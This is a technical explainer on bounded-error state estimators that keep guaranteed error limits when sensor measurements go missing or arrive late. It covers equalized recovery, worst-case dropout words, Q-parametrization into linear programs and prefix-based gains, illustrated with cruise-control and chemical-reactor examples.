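# Necmiye Ozay's bounded-error state estimation robust to missing data

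## What the estimator must guarantee when measurements go missing

In control engineering, state estimation means working out what a machine is doing from incomplete and noisy sensor readings. A system's state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a car on a motorway, these might be its own speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, and its sensors may measure only the first two. An estimator is an algorithm that estimates the whole state by combining the readings with a mathematical model of the system. The estimation error is the true state minus the estimate. In bounded-error estimation, the designer proves in advance how large that error can get.

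Sensor readings can go missing when a flash of light blinds a camera, a leaf drifts in front of a lidar, or a wireless network drops a packet. Necmiye Ozay and Kwesi Rutledge of the University of Michigan, with Sze Zheng Yong, then at Arizona State University, designed estimators whose error stays within known limits through such gaps. In *Optimization-Based Design of Bounded-Error Estimators Robust to Missing Data* (2018), they defined a guarantee called equalized recovery and designed for the worst-case word, a single dropout pattern at least as hard as any that can occur. A year later, in *Prefix-based Bounded-error Estimation with Intermittent Observations*, they let the estimator adapt to the dropouts seen so far. Their journal paper, *Finite horizon constrained control and bounded-error estimation* (2020), combines the two designs, extends them to controllers and supplies the full proofs.

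An estimator of this kind runs a copy of the model alongside the real system. At each time step it predicts the next state, compares the latest measurement with the one the model would have produced, and corrects its prediction by some multiple of the difference. The design problem is to choose this multiple, called the gain. When a measurement is missing, the estimator can only predict, without correcting. If the system is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow by themselves, the error grows at every step without a measurement.

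### Average error and worst-case error

The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which chooses its gains to minimize the expected squared error under assumed probability distributions for the noise. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues extended it to lost data by assuming that each measurement arrives independently with a fixed probability. They proved that, for an unstable system, the expected squared error stays finite if this probability is above a critical value and can otherwise grow without limit. For a system with a single state that grows by a factor a at each step, the critical value is 1 − 1/a².

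Park and Sahai (2013), in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, express the threshold as a loss probability. The filter tolerates any loss probability below 1/a², where a is now the largest growth factor, unless the system has a certain kind of periodicity, which can make the limit much stricter. In one two-state example with growth factors 2 and −2 and a single sensor, periodicity lowers the limit from 1/4 to 1/16.

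A finite expected error does not limit the error on any particular run. Huang and Bitmead, in *Escape time formulation of state estimation and stabilization with intermittent communication* (2013), showed that with Gaussian noise the actual error eventually exceeds any fixed bound, even when the expected squared error stays finite. This is partly because Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the same would happen if no measurements were lost. But limiting the noise would not be enough, because independent losses allow any number of consecutive measurements to go missing, and an unstable error keeps growing until measurements resume.

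This matters for safety because a controller acts on the estimated state, which can differ from the true one. Mickelin, Ozay and Murray pointed out in *Synthesis of Correct-by-construction Control Protocols for Hybrid Systems Using Partial State Information* (2014) that the true state can be outside a safe region even when the estimate is inside it, so the designer needs an upper bound on the error. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is never wrong by more than half a metre, half a metre of extra margin is enough. That margin may not be enough if half a metre is only the average error, because individual errors can be larger. A proof that the error eventually becomes small is also insufficient, since the car can crash before then. Rutledge and colleagues therefore wrote in 2018 that methods which optimize expected performance "do not apply" to their problem.

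The worst-case approach has drawbacks. It needs known limits on the noise, and if a radar's error exceeds its stated limit even once, the proof no longer applies from then on. The bound must also cover combinations of bad noise, bad starting error and bad timing that may almost never occur together, so it can be much larger than the typical error. Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, consider probabilistic estimators sufficient for non-critical uses and reserve guaranteed bounds for safety-critical ones.

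Some looseness also comes from the computation. An estimator could in principle track every state consistent with the data, but Blanchini and Sznaier (2012), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Synthesizing Bounded Complexity ℓ∞ Filters*, noted that one cannot know beforehand how complex that set will become. Rutledge, Yong and Ozay instead bound only the largest component of the error in absolute value (its infinity norm, written ‖·‖). This gives a box around the estimate, which may contain many states that the data have already ruled out.

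### The system and its possible dropouts

In the model, the state moves from one step to the next according to

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + f + w(t)

The sensor has two modes, one for a measurement that arrives and one for a measurement that does not:

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t) when q(t) = 1, and no measurement when q(t) = 0

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the input (braking, for example), and y(t) is the measurement. The designer knows the matrices A, B and C and the constant f. The disturbance w(t) and the sensor noise v(t) are unknown, but their sizes never exceed the known limits ηw and ηv. The model assigns no probabilities to values within those limits. The system is affine, meaning that the next state is a linear function of the present state and input, plus a constant and noise.

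The estimate x̂(t) follows the same equation without the noise, and with a correction term ue(t) subtracted. Subtracting the estimate from the true state gives the error, ξ(t) = x(t) − x̂(t), which evolves as

ξ(t+1) = Aξ(t) + ue(t) + w(t)

The input and the constant cancel out, so how hard the driver brakes does not affect the error, provided the model is right. The correction may use every measurement up to and including y(t), so a reading taken now improves the estimate only from the next step onward.

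If q(t) is always 0, no estimator can help, so the designer has to state which dropouts are possible, perhaps from a network device's specification. Rutledge and colleagues do this with a missing-data language L, a set of words of length T. Each word is a string of 1s and 0s that records at which steps a measurement arrives. The estimator can detect at each step whether a measurement has arrived, but not which word is under way, and the guarantee has to hold for every word in L.

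A language can express the rule that at least m of any k consecutive measurements arrive, known as (m,k)-firmness. The designer lists every word of length T in which each stretch of k symbols contains at least m ones. If at least two of any three measurements must arrive, six of the sixteen possible four-step words qualify: 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 and 0110. The list enforces the rule only within a single window of T steps. When 0111 follows 1110, two measurements in a row are missing, which breaks the rule even though both words are on the list. Hassaan and Yong, in *System-Level Recurrent State Estimators for Affine Systems Subject to Data Losses* (2022), noted that fixed-length languages do not directly handle such rules over an unlimited horizon, and instead used automata, which are diagrams whose paths generate the allowed patterns.

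The guarantee lists patterns of missing data instead of a loss rate because two patterns with the same loss rate can differ in whether the state can be recovered. In *Observability and controllability analysis of linear systems subject to data losses*, Jungers, Kundu and Heemels (2016) give an example in which two numbers swap places at every step and the sensor reads only the second place. If every other measurement is missing, the sensor reads the same number each time and never the other. If two measurements arrive and the next two are missing, in the repeating pattern 1100, just as many are lost but the sensor reads both numbers.

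### From equalized performance to equalized recovery

The older guarantee is equalized performance, which Rutledge, Yong and Ozay credit to Blanchini and Sznaier. An estimator has equalized performance at level M if ‖ξ(t)‖ ≤ M implies ‖ξ(t+1)‖ ≤ M, so an error ξ that starts within M stays within M.

Mickelin and colleagues gave a simple test for this guarantee. With sensor noise included, the test for a constant gain L is ‖A − LC‖ + ‖L‖ηv/M + ηw/M ≤ 1, where the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values and the disturbance enters the state directly. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. In 2018 Rutledge and colleagues gave a three-state system with no sensor noise and a disturbance of up to 0.6M, for which the left side is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The system fails the test, yet the error at the next step never exceeds 0.6M, because the old error and the new disturbance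 affect different components and so never add together.

Other systems cannot meet the requirement at all. In the cruise-control model of the same paper, the sensors do not measure the speed of the car ahead. An error of 1 in that speed can grow to 1.05 over the first half-second step, because nothing corrects it and the other car's acceleration, up to 0.1, can add 0.05. No full-state estimator of the kind considered in the paper achieves equalized performance for this model at any level, even with every measurement present. The speed can be inferred from successive distance readings a little later, however, and the error can then come back down.

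Equalized recovery allows for this. An estimator achieves it at time t0, with recovery level M1, intermediate level M2 ≥ M1 and recovery time T, if every starting error with ‖ξ(t0)‖ ≤ M1 leads to

- ‖ξ(t)‖ ≤ M2 for all t from t0 to t0 + T, and
- ‖ξ(t0 + T)‖ ≤ M1.

With missing data, both conditions must hold for every word in the language and all noise within the limits. For the cruise-control model with nothing missing, Rutledge and colleagues found that M1 = 1 and T = 6 require an M2 of only 1.05, which is the growth in that first step. Equalized performance is the special case where T = 1 and M1 = M2 = M, which leaves two moments, t0 and t0 + 1, and one bound for both. Because the error ends a window within the same bound as it started, another window can follow immediately.

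### A one-number illustration

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the papers. The state is a single number that grows by a fifth at each step:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t), |w(t)| ≤ 0.1, |v(t)| ≤ 0.05

Let M1 = 0.2. With gain L, the error evolves as ξ(t+1) = (1.2 − L)ξ(t) + w(t) − Lv(t). If the measurement is missing, the error goes uncorrected and can reach 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.34. If the next measurement arrives, a gain of 1.2 cancels the old error, leaving only the new disturbance and the amplified sensor noise, which total at most 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.16. So for the word 01, the estimator achieves equalized recovery with M1 = 0.2, M2 = 0.34 and T = 2. It does not achieve equalized performance at 0.2, because the error can exceed 0.2 after the missing measurement.

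Two missing steps in a row let the error reach 1.2 × 0.34 + 0.1 = 0.508, and one measurement still brings it back to 0.16. Recovery also depends on the order of events. The words 01 and 10 have the same number of dropouts, but for 10 the error falls to 0.16 first and then rises to 0.292, so the error ends the window above 0.2 and recovery fails. With no measurements, the error bound grows without limit, so no M2 holds indefinitely.

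No estimator can guarantee an M1 below 0.16 for this system, even if every measurement arrives. Suppose the sensor reads 0. The state may be 0.05 with noise of −0.05, or −0.05 with noise of 0.05. One step later, the disturbance can carry the first to 0.16 and the second to −0.16, and any single estimate misses one of them by at least 0.16. Starting with a smaller error does not help, since the disturbance alone can move the state by 0.1 in either direction and restore the ambiguity.

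The critical arrival probability of Sinopoli and colleagues is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.31. If each measurement arrives independently with probability 0.9, well above that threshold, the expected squared error is finite. Yet a run of five losses begins at any given step with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and over such a run an error of 0.2 can grow to 1.24. At two readings a second, 100,000 steps take about 14 hours. The proof does not cover this case if the missing-data language rules out five losses in a row, but the network can still produce it.

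### Why recovery is not the same as detectability

Detectability is an older notion in control theory of when sensors provide enough information. Jungers and colleagues extended it to systems with data loss. Their model has no noise, with x(t+1) = Ax(t) and y(t) = Cx(t) whenever a measurement arrives. The system is detectable if, for every allowed infinite dropout pattern, the state converges to zero from any starting point that produces only zero readings. For estimation, this means that any part of the error that never affects the received measurements must shrink to zero by itself.

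Rutledge and colleagues (2020) proved two propositions that relate detectability to equalized recovery. If a system is detectable, then for any M1 > 0 there are M2 and T for which an estimator achieves equalized recovery. The proof splits the starting state into two parts. The part that the sensors never reveal shrinks on its own, so the estimator can wait for it to do so. The other part shows up in the measurements after a finite time.

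The other proposition is that the converse fails, meaning that equalized recovery does not imply detectability. The counterexample is x(t+1) = x(t), y(t) = 0, where the state never changes and the sensor always reads zero, so the measurements give no information about the state. The system is not detectable, because a nonzero state produces zero output and never decays. But if the estimate is always 0, the error always equals the starting state, so an error that starts within M1 stays within M1. Equalized recovery therefore holds for every T, every M1 and every M2 ≥ M1.

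Both propositions concern systems without noise. If a disturbance of at most ηw per step is added to the counterexample, the error can reach M1 + Tηw after T steps, so recovery is impossible for every T. Noise also means that M1 can no longer be chosen freely. In the one-number example, a single noiseless reading of y = x determines the state exactly, so M1 can be as small as one likes, but with noise it again cannot go below 0.16. In 2018, Rutledge and colleagues made a weaker claim about noisy systems, that a standard estimator achieves recovery for *large enough* M1, M2 and T if the system is detectable and no data are missing. The values required depend on the matrices, the noise limits and the dropout patterns, and finding them takes an optimization for anything bigger than a one-number example.

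## Designing one estimator for the worst dropout pattern

In 2018, Rutledge and colleagues set up an optimization that takes as inputs the model, the noise limits, the allowed dropout patterns and the three numbers M1, M2 and T. It searches for gains that achieve equalized recovery with those numbers, choosing the gains for all T steps together before the estimator runs.

### Corrections that use past measurements

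A basic estimator corrects its prediction using only the latest measurement. The 2018 estimator uses every measurement since the start of the window. Let d(t) = y(t) − Cx̂(t) be the discrepancy between a measurement and its predicted value, with d(t) = 0 if the measurement is missing. The correction at step t is

ue(t) = u0(t) + F(t,t0)d(t0) + … + F(t,t)d(t)

The gain F(t,τ) sets how strongly the discrepancy at step τ affects the correction at step t, and u0(t) is a fixed offset. Past measurements are useful because successive distance readings reveal speed.

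Searching for F directly is hard. Take the one-number system from before, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + w(t) with y(t) = x(t) + v(t), and suppose that both measurements in a two-step window arrive, at steps 0 and 1. The second correction responds to a discrepancy that the first correction has already changed. By the end of the window, the starting error has therefore been multiplied by

(1.2 + F(1,1))(1.2 + F(0,0)) + F(1,0)

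This contains the product of two unknown gains, which can make the problem nonconvex. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions is always a solution, and standard algorithms reliably find the best one. With the product, two sets of gains can satisfy the bounds when their average does not, and a search can settle on a poor solution even though better ones exist.

### The change of variables

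Skaf and Boyd (2010), in *Design of Affine Controllers via Convex Optimization*, used a change of variables called Q-parametrization to remove the same difficulty from controller design. This change of variables also works for estimators because the correction ue affects the error as a control input affects a machine.

The first step is to write the whole window as one set of equations. Let ξ now stand for the errors at all steps, stacked in one long vector, and stack w, v, ue, u0 and d in the same way. Then

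ξ = Jξ(t0) + S(ue + w), d = C̄ξ + v, ue = Fd + u0

The matrices J and S contain powers of A, which carry the starting error and each later disturbance or correction forward through the window. C̄ applies C at each step from which a measurement is available. The new variables are

Q = F(I − C̄SF)⁻¹ and r = (I + QC̄S)u0

where I is the identity matrix. Substituting them gives

ξ = (S + SQC̄S)w + SQv + (I + SQC̄)Jξ(t0) + Sr

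which is linear in Q and r. The products disappear because Q multiplies different quantities from F. F acts on the discrepancies that actually occur, and these depend on earlier corrections. Q acts on the discrepancies that would have occurred if the estimator had made no corrections. In the two-step example, Q(0,0) = F(0,0), Q(1,1) = F(1,1) and Q(1,0) = F(1,0) + F(1,1)F(0,0). The multiplier of the starting error becomes 1.44 + 1.2Q(0,0) + 1.2Q(1,1) + Q(1,0), with no products left.

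After the search, the designer computes the gains F = (I + QC̄S)⁻¹Q and the offsets u0 = (I + QC̄S)⁻¹r. The inverse always exists because a correction can affect only later measurements. Every F corresponds to exactly one Q, so the substitution leaves the set of possible designs unchanged. It also preserves causality, because the blocks of F that would use future measurements are zero exactly when the same blocks of Q are.

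### From all possible noise to a linear program

The bounds M1 and M2 must hold for every starting error and every noise sequence within the limits, which makes infinitely many conditions. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, describe a standard way to reduce such conditions to a finite number:

1. Replace "for all noise" with the worst case, the maximum over all allowed noise.
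2. Replace this maximum with its dual, a minimization problem that has the same optimal value.
3. Drop the minimization. Any feasible point of the dual gives an upper limit on the worst case, so it is enough to find one that satisfies the bound.

When each uncertain quantity has its own upper and lower limit, the result is simple. In the one-number example with M1 = 0.2, the error after one step is (1.2 + Q(0,0))ξ(0) + w(0) + Q(0,0)v(0). Its largest possible size is

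0.2|1.2 + Q(0,0)| + 0.1 + 0.05|Q(0,0)|

and this must not exceed M2. A new variable p can replace an absolute value |z| if p ≥ z and p ≥ −z, which leaves only linear inequalities. The dual variables do this job for the full problem, where one set enforces M2 throughout the window and another enforces M1 at its end.

The result is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Rutledge and colleagues reported in 2020 that the program for the cruise-control example below had 1,999 variables and took a quarter of a second to solve. The same program can minimize M2, but it can't minimize M1 directly because M1 multiplies the dual variables. The designer instead solves the program for a series of M1 values and compares the results. Finding the shortest T takes a similar search.

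For a single known pattern, the linear program has a solution exactly when some estimator of this form achieves equalized recovery. The corrections in this form are affine functions of the measurements, and Skaf and Boyd point out that affine rules are not optimal in general, so a nonlinear estimator might still succeed when the program has no solution.

### The worst-case word

With several possible patterns, the change of variables no longer works directly. C̄ depends on which measurements arrive, so the same F corresponds to a different Q for each pattern. Requiring all these Qs to come from one F would bring back the products.

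The 2018 solution is to replace the whole language with a single word that keeps a measurement only if it arrives in every pattern. This is a bitwise AND, which puts a 1 in a position only if all the words have a 1 there. For the cruise-control study, the language was

111111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111101

All five words have a 1 in the first and last positions, but each of the four middle positions has a 0 in some word. The worst-case word is therefore 100001.

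The linear program then designs gains for this word alone. The gains are zero for the four middle measurements, so the estimator ignores those measurements even when they arrive. Its error bounds therefore hold for all five patterns. However, a car with perfect reception gets the same estimates as one that loses four readings in a row, a loss that none of the five patterns allows.

When several patterns are possible, the condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the one-number system, suppose M1 = 0.2 and the possible patterns are 011 and 101. Their worst-case word is 001, for which the error can reach 0.508 before the third measurement arrives. But an estimator that applies the gain of 1.2 whenever a measurement arrives, regardless of the pattern, keeps the error within 0.34 for 011 and 0.292 for 101, and the bound ends at 0.16 in both cases. The worst-case design rules out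 this estimator because it discards the first two measurements in advance.

The worst-case word can make the problem unsolvable. If every measurement is missing from at least one pattern, the word is all zeros, and an unstable system usually cannot recover without measurements, even if each actual pattern contains many of them.

### The cruise-control numbers by hand

An adaptive cruise controller keeps a car at a set speed, or at a safe distance behind a slower car. The model has three states: the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead (the headway) and the lead car's speed. The sensors measure the first two, each with an error of up to 0.05. One step lasts 0.5 seconds, and the lead car's acceleration a is unknown but never exceeds 0.1 m/s². Without corrections, the errors in own speed, headway and lead speed (e1, e2 and e3) evolve as

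e1(t+1) = 0.9964e1(t)

e2(t+1) = e2(t) − 0.4991e1(t) + 0.5e3(t) + 0.125a(t)

e3(t+1) = e3(t) + 0.5a(t)

The own-speed error shrinks slightly because of drag. Rutledge and colleagues set M1 = 1 and T = 6, a three-second window, and minimized M2.

With no dropouts, the answer is the 1.05 given earlier, which is the starting error of 1 in the unmeasured lead speed plus its growth of 0.5 × 0.1 in the first step. The other two errors stay smaller during this step. Because of this growth, no full-order estimator (one that estimates all three states) can achieve equalized performance.

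With the five patterns above, M2 rises to 2.9864. Under the worst-case word, the estimator uses the first reading and then nothing until the sixth, 2.5 seconds later. The headway error just before that reading takes effect has four parts:

| Source | Largest contribution (m) |
|---|---|
| Headway sensor error in the first reading | 0.05 |
| Initial lead-speed error of 1 m/s over 2.5 s | 2.5 |
| Lead-car acceleration, ½ × 0.1 × 2.5² | 0.3125 |
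| Own-speed sensor error of 0.05 m/s over 2.5 s, with drag | 0.1239 |
| Total | 2.9864 |

No estimator could do better with only these readings. All four errors can take either sign without changing the first reading, so the true headway can lie 2.9864 metres to either side of the middle value. Any estimate is at least that far from one of these two extremes.

Of the two values of M2, 1.05 limits the error in the lead car's speed, in metres per second, and 2.9864 limits the error in distance, in metres. The infinity norm ignores these units, so changing the units of one state could change which error counts as the largest.

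Most of the 2.9864 comes from choosing M1 = 1, but the error at the end of the window is much smaller than 1. Dividing the change in headway between the two readings by 2.5 seconds gives the lead car's average speed to within about 0.09 m/s, and its acceleration can add at most 0.175 m/s by the end of the window. The final lead-speed error is therefore below 0.27, however large it was at the start, and the other two errors are smaller. M1 = 0.27 is thus achievable, which lowers the second row of the table from 2.5 to 0.675 and the total to about 1.16.

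Hassaan, Shen and Yong (2021), in *Equalized Recovery State Estimators for Linear Systems with Delayed and Missing Observations*, made the recovery level one of the variables in the optimization. Their estimator also adapts its gains to the dropouts seen so far. On the same cruise-control model, with one of the four middle readings missing, its largest error bound was 1.1498 when they fixed the recovery level at 1, and 0.3991 when they optimized it. The resulting problem contains products of variables, so it is no longer a linear program.

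### Making one window's guarantee last

A three-second guarantee is too short for a car that drives for an hour. The simplest way to extend it is to reuse the same gains every T steps, which works because each window ends with the estimation error within the bound M1 that the next window requires. The dropout pattern may differ between windows, as long as each pattern is in the language.

This makes the windows start and end at fixed times. In the cruise-control language, the first and last of every six readings must arrive, so a single dropout at either point breaks the assumption, though the same dropout one step further inside the window would be harmless. Blinded cameras and lost packets need not follow this schedule. The designer could add words that begin or end with 0, but the worst-case word would then lose those readings too.

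A second option is to start the window when a measurement goes missing. While measurements arrive, the car runs an ordinary estimator with equalized performance at some level M. When one is missing, it switches to a recovery estimator designed for words that begin with 0. It switches back T steps later, when the error is again within M. This option doesn't work for the full-order cruise-control model, which has no ordinary estimator with equalized performance.

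Rutledge and colleagues therefore used a reduced-order estimator, which estimates only the lead car's speed and takes the other two states from the sensors. It achieves equalized performance at 0.4102. They assumed a dropout lasts at most 1.5 seconds (three readings) and that all readings then arrive until the window ends. They tried different window lengths and found that the shortest recovery takes eight steps, or four seconds, with an intermediate level of 0.5249. The window is longer than the dropout because the error needs time to shrink after measurements resume. A second dropout during that time would fall outside the language.

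The reduced-order estimator must also know one step ahead that a reading will not arrive. Its estimate for a given step uses the measurement from that same step, and in this scheme the recovery window begins one step before the first missing reading. Advance knowledge is possible when a network schedules its gaps, but not when an unexpected flash of light causes them. The full-order estimator uses measurements only up to the previous step and can switch without looking ahead.

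Both ways of extending the guarantee also assume that the error is within M1 at the start of the first window. If the initial error is larger, Hassaan and colleagues suggest first running any estimator whose error shrinks over time until the error is within M1. The designer needs a proven limit on how long this takes, because the error can't be measured while the estimator runs. Alternatively, they suggest solving the design problem again with the larger starting error, still requiring the error to end within M1, and repeating this in stages if one window is not enough.

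### Patterns without a fixed window

In 2022, Hassaan and Yong used automata instead of a fixed window. For the earlier rule that at least two of any three consecutive measurements arrive, the automaton has four nodes, which record the last three measurements: 111, 110, 101 and 011. From 111 or 011, the next measurement may arrive or go missing. From 110 or 101 it must arrive, because one of the last two measurements is missing. Paths through the automaton produce every allowed sequence of any length, so a dropout near a window boundary is no longer a special case.

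Each node has its own error bound. The nodes where the pattern can branch, here 111 and 011, are called recurrent nodes, and the designer computes a separate set of gains for each path from one recurrent node to the next. Two of the four paths start at 111. One returns directly to 111 when a measurement arrives, and the other passes through 110 and 101 to reach 011 after a dropout. From 011, a measurement likewise leads to 111, and a dropout leads back to 011. An error that starts within the bound of the first node must stay within the bound of each node along the path. Hassaan and Yong call this property recurrent recovery. Equalized recovery is the case where a path starts and ends with the same bound.

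The estimator must know its current node, and from there it can follow the path by checking whether each measurement arrives. The design problem is harder than a linear program because each bound limits the error at the end of one path and is also the starting error for another, which again produces products of variables. A solver may not find the smallest possible bounds, but any solution that satisfies the constraints still gives a valid guarantee.

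Hassaan and Yong tested the method on a model of a chemical reactor with four states, a time step of 0.05 seconds, sensor noise of up to 0.05 and no disturbance. The error bounds were 0.3556 at node 111, 0.5726 at 110, 0.3541 at 101 and 0.3519 at 011. The bound rises by about 60 per cent after a missing measurement, and a single new measurement brings it back down. Replacing their change of variables with the one Rutledge and colleagues used gave the same four bounds.

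The path from 111 directly back to 111 lasts one step and has the same starting and final bounds, so the estimator must have equalized performance whenever measurements keep arriving. The reactor model allows this, but the full-order cruise-control model does not. For that model, this automaton has no solution at any error level, even though the fixed six-step window has one.

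## Adapting the estimator to the dropouts seen so far

Rutledge and colleagues use two patterns, 1011 and 1101, to show how the worst-case design wastes measurements. The design treats both as the worst-case word, 1001, so it ignores the third measurement of 1011 and the second of 1101.

Finding good gains for each pattern separately does not prove that a working estimator exists. The estimator must make its first correction as soon as the first measurement arrives, when both patterns are still possible. If the two sets of gains give different first corrections, the estimator has no way to determine which set to use. The pattern can be identified one step later, because a missing measurement means 1011 and an arriving one means 1101.

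### Gains that depend on the prefix

In 2019, Rutledge and colleagues solved this by letting the gains depend on the prefix, the part of the pattern observed so far. If p is the prefix at step t, the correction is

ue(t) = u0(t,p) + F(t,t0,p)d(t0) + … + F(t,t,p)d(t)

For the two patterns above, the designer needs gains for the prefixes 1, 10, 11, 101, 110, 1011 and 1101. In the optimization, each complete pattern has its own matrix F and offsets u0, and extra constraints make these equal across patterns for as long as their prefixes are the same. The patterns 1011 and 1101 share only the gain and offset of the first step. In the cruise-control language, 111011 and 111101 share those of the first three steps.

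A time-based estimator, whose gains depend only on the time step, is a prefix-based estimator that uses the same gains for all prefixes of the same length. The best prefix-based estimator is therefore always at least as good as the best time-based one.

### Why the problem stays convex

Q-parametrization, the change of variables from F to Q, made the design problem convex for a single pattern. Extra constraints on F usually make the problem nonconvex again, because an entry of Q can depend on several entries of F.

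The two-step example from the previous section shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the second measurement may or may not arrive, so the patterns are 11 and 10. For both, F(0,0) = Q(0,0). But for 11,

F(1,0) = Q(1,0) − Q(1,1)Q(0,0)

while for 10, F(1,0) is simply Q(1,0), because there is no second measurement for the first correction to affect. A time-based estimator must use the same F(1,0) for both patterns, and this brings a product of unknowns back into the problem. A prefix-based estimator can use different values, because by then the prefixes differ. It needs only the same F(0,0), which means the same Q(0,0).

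The main theorem of the 2019 paper extends this to any set of patterns. It relies on the matrices being block lower triangular, which means that later steps cannot affect earlier ones. Let [X]j be the leading block of a matrix X, the part that covers the first j steps. For block lower triangular matrices, the leading block of a product is the product of the leading blocks, and the same holds for inverses. The definition of Q therefore gives

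[Q]j = [F]j(I − [C̄]j[S]j[F]j)⁻¹

If two patterns share their first j symbols, the same measurements have arrived, so they have the same [C̄]j. Every pattern has the same S. Equal leading blocks of F therefore give equal leading blocks of Q. The same argument, applied to the formula for recovering F from Q, gives the converse, and it also covers the offsets.

The requirement that two patterns share the same gains for as long as their prefixes match becomes a set of linear equations in the entries of the Qs, so the design problem is still a linear program. It has a solution exactly when some prefix-based estimator of this form achieves equalized recovery for every pattern in the language. The prefix-based estimator is more flexible than one with time-based gains and also easier to optimize, because designing time-based gains for several patterns involves products of unknowns.

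### The cruise-control result

For the cruise-control model with M1 = 1 and T = 6, the worst-case word gave an M2 of 2.9864. Rutledge and colleagues reported M2 values of 1.1490 in 2019 and 1.1498 in 2020 with prefix-based gains.

The hardest pattern is 101111, where the second measurement is missing. The estimate for step 2 then depends on a single reading taken one second earlier. Four errors add up in the headway:

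- 0.05 m from the headway sensor
- 1 m from an initial lead-speed error of 1 m/s over one second
- 0.05 m from the lead car's acceleration (½ × 0.1 × 1²)
- 0.0498 m from the own-speed sensor, whose error of 0.05 m/s acts for one second and shrinks slightly because of drag

The total is 1.1498. No estimator can guarantee less, for the same reason as with 2.9864. The 2019 figure is slightly below this limit, so it is probably a misprint. The 2020 language also includes the pattern with no dropouts, but this cannot explain the difference, because both languages contain 101111.

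In 2019 Rutledge and colleagues also simulated both estimators with 100 random sets of starting errors and noise, and every estimation error stayed within its bound. The proof already implies this, so the simulations mainly check the software.

M2 is a single bound for the whole window, although the error may come close to it at only one step. Hassaan and colleagues therefore gave each step and each prefix its own bound. On the same model with M1 = 1, their largest bound is also 1.1498, but the bound is lower at other steps.

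### How much of the gain comes from adapting

Unlike the worst-case design, the prefix-based estimator uses every measurement that arrives and adapts its gains to the dropouts seen so far. The published comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences. Adding a time-based estimator that uses every arriving measurement would separate them. The calculations below, which do not come from the papers, compare all three designs.

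| Example | Worst-case word | Time-based, using all arrivals | Prefix-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-number system, M2 | 0.4504 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| Cruise control, M2 | 2.9864 | 1.1498 | 1.1498 |
| Object at constant speed, final speed error | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |

The first row uses the earlier one-number system with M1 = 0.2 and the patterns 1011 and 1101. Under the worst-case word, the error bound is 0.16 after the first measurement and grows to 0.292 and then 0.4504 over the two steps that the estimator treats as missing. If the estimator instead applies the same gain of 1.2 to every measurement that arrives, the error never exceeds 0.292. Adapting the gain cannot improve on this, because 0.292 is the smallest possible bound after one measurement and one dropout.

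For cruise control, a simple schedule gives the same result. Whenever measurements arrive, the estimator resets the estimates of own speed and headway to the readings. It also corrects the lead-speed estimate by twice the headway discrepancy at step 1, by the discrepancy itself at step 2, and not at all at other steps. It then predicts the next state.

The factor at step 1 is 2 because a lead-speed error has had half a second to affect the headway. If the step 1 measurement is missing, the error has had a full second by step 2, so the right factor is 1. If it arrived, the discrepancy at step 2 is small and the extra correction does little harm. The error stays within 1.1498 for all five patterns and ends below 0.53, within the required 1. The whole improvement over 2.9864 therefore comes from using measurements that the worst-case design discards.

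Adapting does matter in the third example. An object moves along a line at constant speed, and a noiseless sensor reads its position once a second. The starting estimates may be wrong by up to 1 m and 1 m/s, and the possible patterns are 101 and 011. For 101, the two readings are two seconds apart, so the final discrepancy is twice the speed error and the right gain is 1/2. For 011, they are one second apart and the right gain is 1. A prefix-based estimator can use the right gain for each pattern and remove the speed error completely. A time-based estimator must use the same gain for both, and the best choice, 2/3, leaves a speed error of up to 1/3 m/s. Under the worst-case word, 001, only one reading is left and the speed error can still be 0.5 m/s.

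So the value of adapting depends on whether different patterns need different gains. Even when they do not, the prefix-based program is more practical because it finds the best bound by linear programming, whereas the cruise-control schedule above had to be worked out by hand.

### Measurements that arrive late

A network can also delay a measurement without losing it. Hassaan and colleagues describe each pattern by its delays, so 010 means the second of three measurements arrives one step late. A measurement delayed beyond the end of the window counts as missing.

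Different delay patterns can give the estimator the same data. With two measurements and delays of up to two steps, there are nine patterns. If the second measurement is late, it misses the last correction whether the delay is one step or two, so the estimator can distinguish only six cases. The designer needs one set of gains for each case, and any two sets must match for as long as the estimator has received the same data in both cases.

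Delays complicate the convexity result because the gains for a late measurement are zero only until it arrives, while those for a lost one are zero throughout the window. Hassaan, Shen and Yong (2021) proved in *Path-Dependent Controller and Estimator Synthesis with Robustness to Delayed and Missing Data* that the result still holds if the estimator discards late measurements, but they considered it unclear whether it holds otherwise.

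The same triangular argument suggests that it does. No correction can depend on a measurement before it arrives, so Q has zeros for that measurement at the same steps as F, and the leading blocks still match. Hassaan and colleagues instead used variables based on an additional observer inside the estimator. Their formulation also contains products of unknowns, but they report that fixing the observer's gains in advance gives a linear program with no loss of performance.

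They tested the method on the chemical reactor model described earlier, with a window of five steps, delays of up to two steps and a final measurement that always arrives on time. This gives 81 possible delay patterns. With M1 = 0.33, the largest error bound was 0.6912. In 50 simulations of one pattern, the errors stayed within the bounds, while those of a Kalman-type filter for random delays went far outside them. That filter minimizes the average error and guarantees no bound, so the test does not show how the new bounds compare with those of other worst-case methods.

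### Switches that the controller cannot see

An estimator can tell immediately whether a measurement has arrived, but other changes are hidden, such as a gust of wind reaching a drone. In *Belief-prefix Control for Autonomously Dodging Switching Disturbances* (2020), Rutledge and Ozay designed controllers for systems whose disturbance limits switch in this hidden way. The designer again lists the possible sequences, but the controller must use its measurements and inputs to infer which ones may be occurring.

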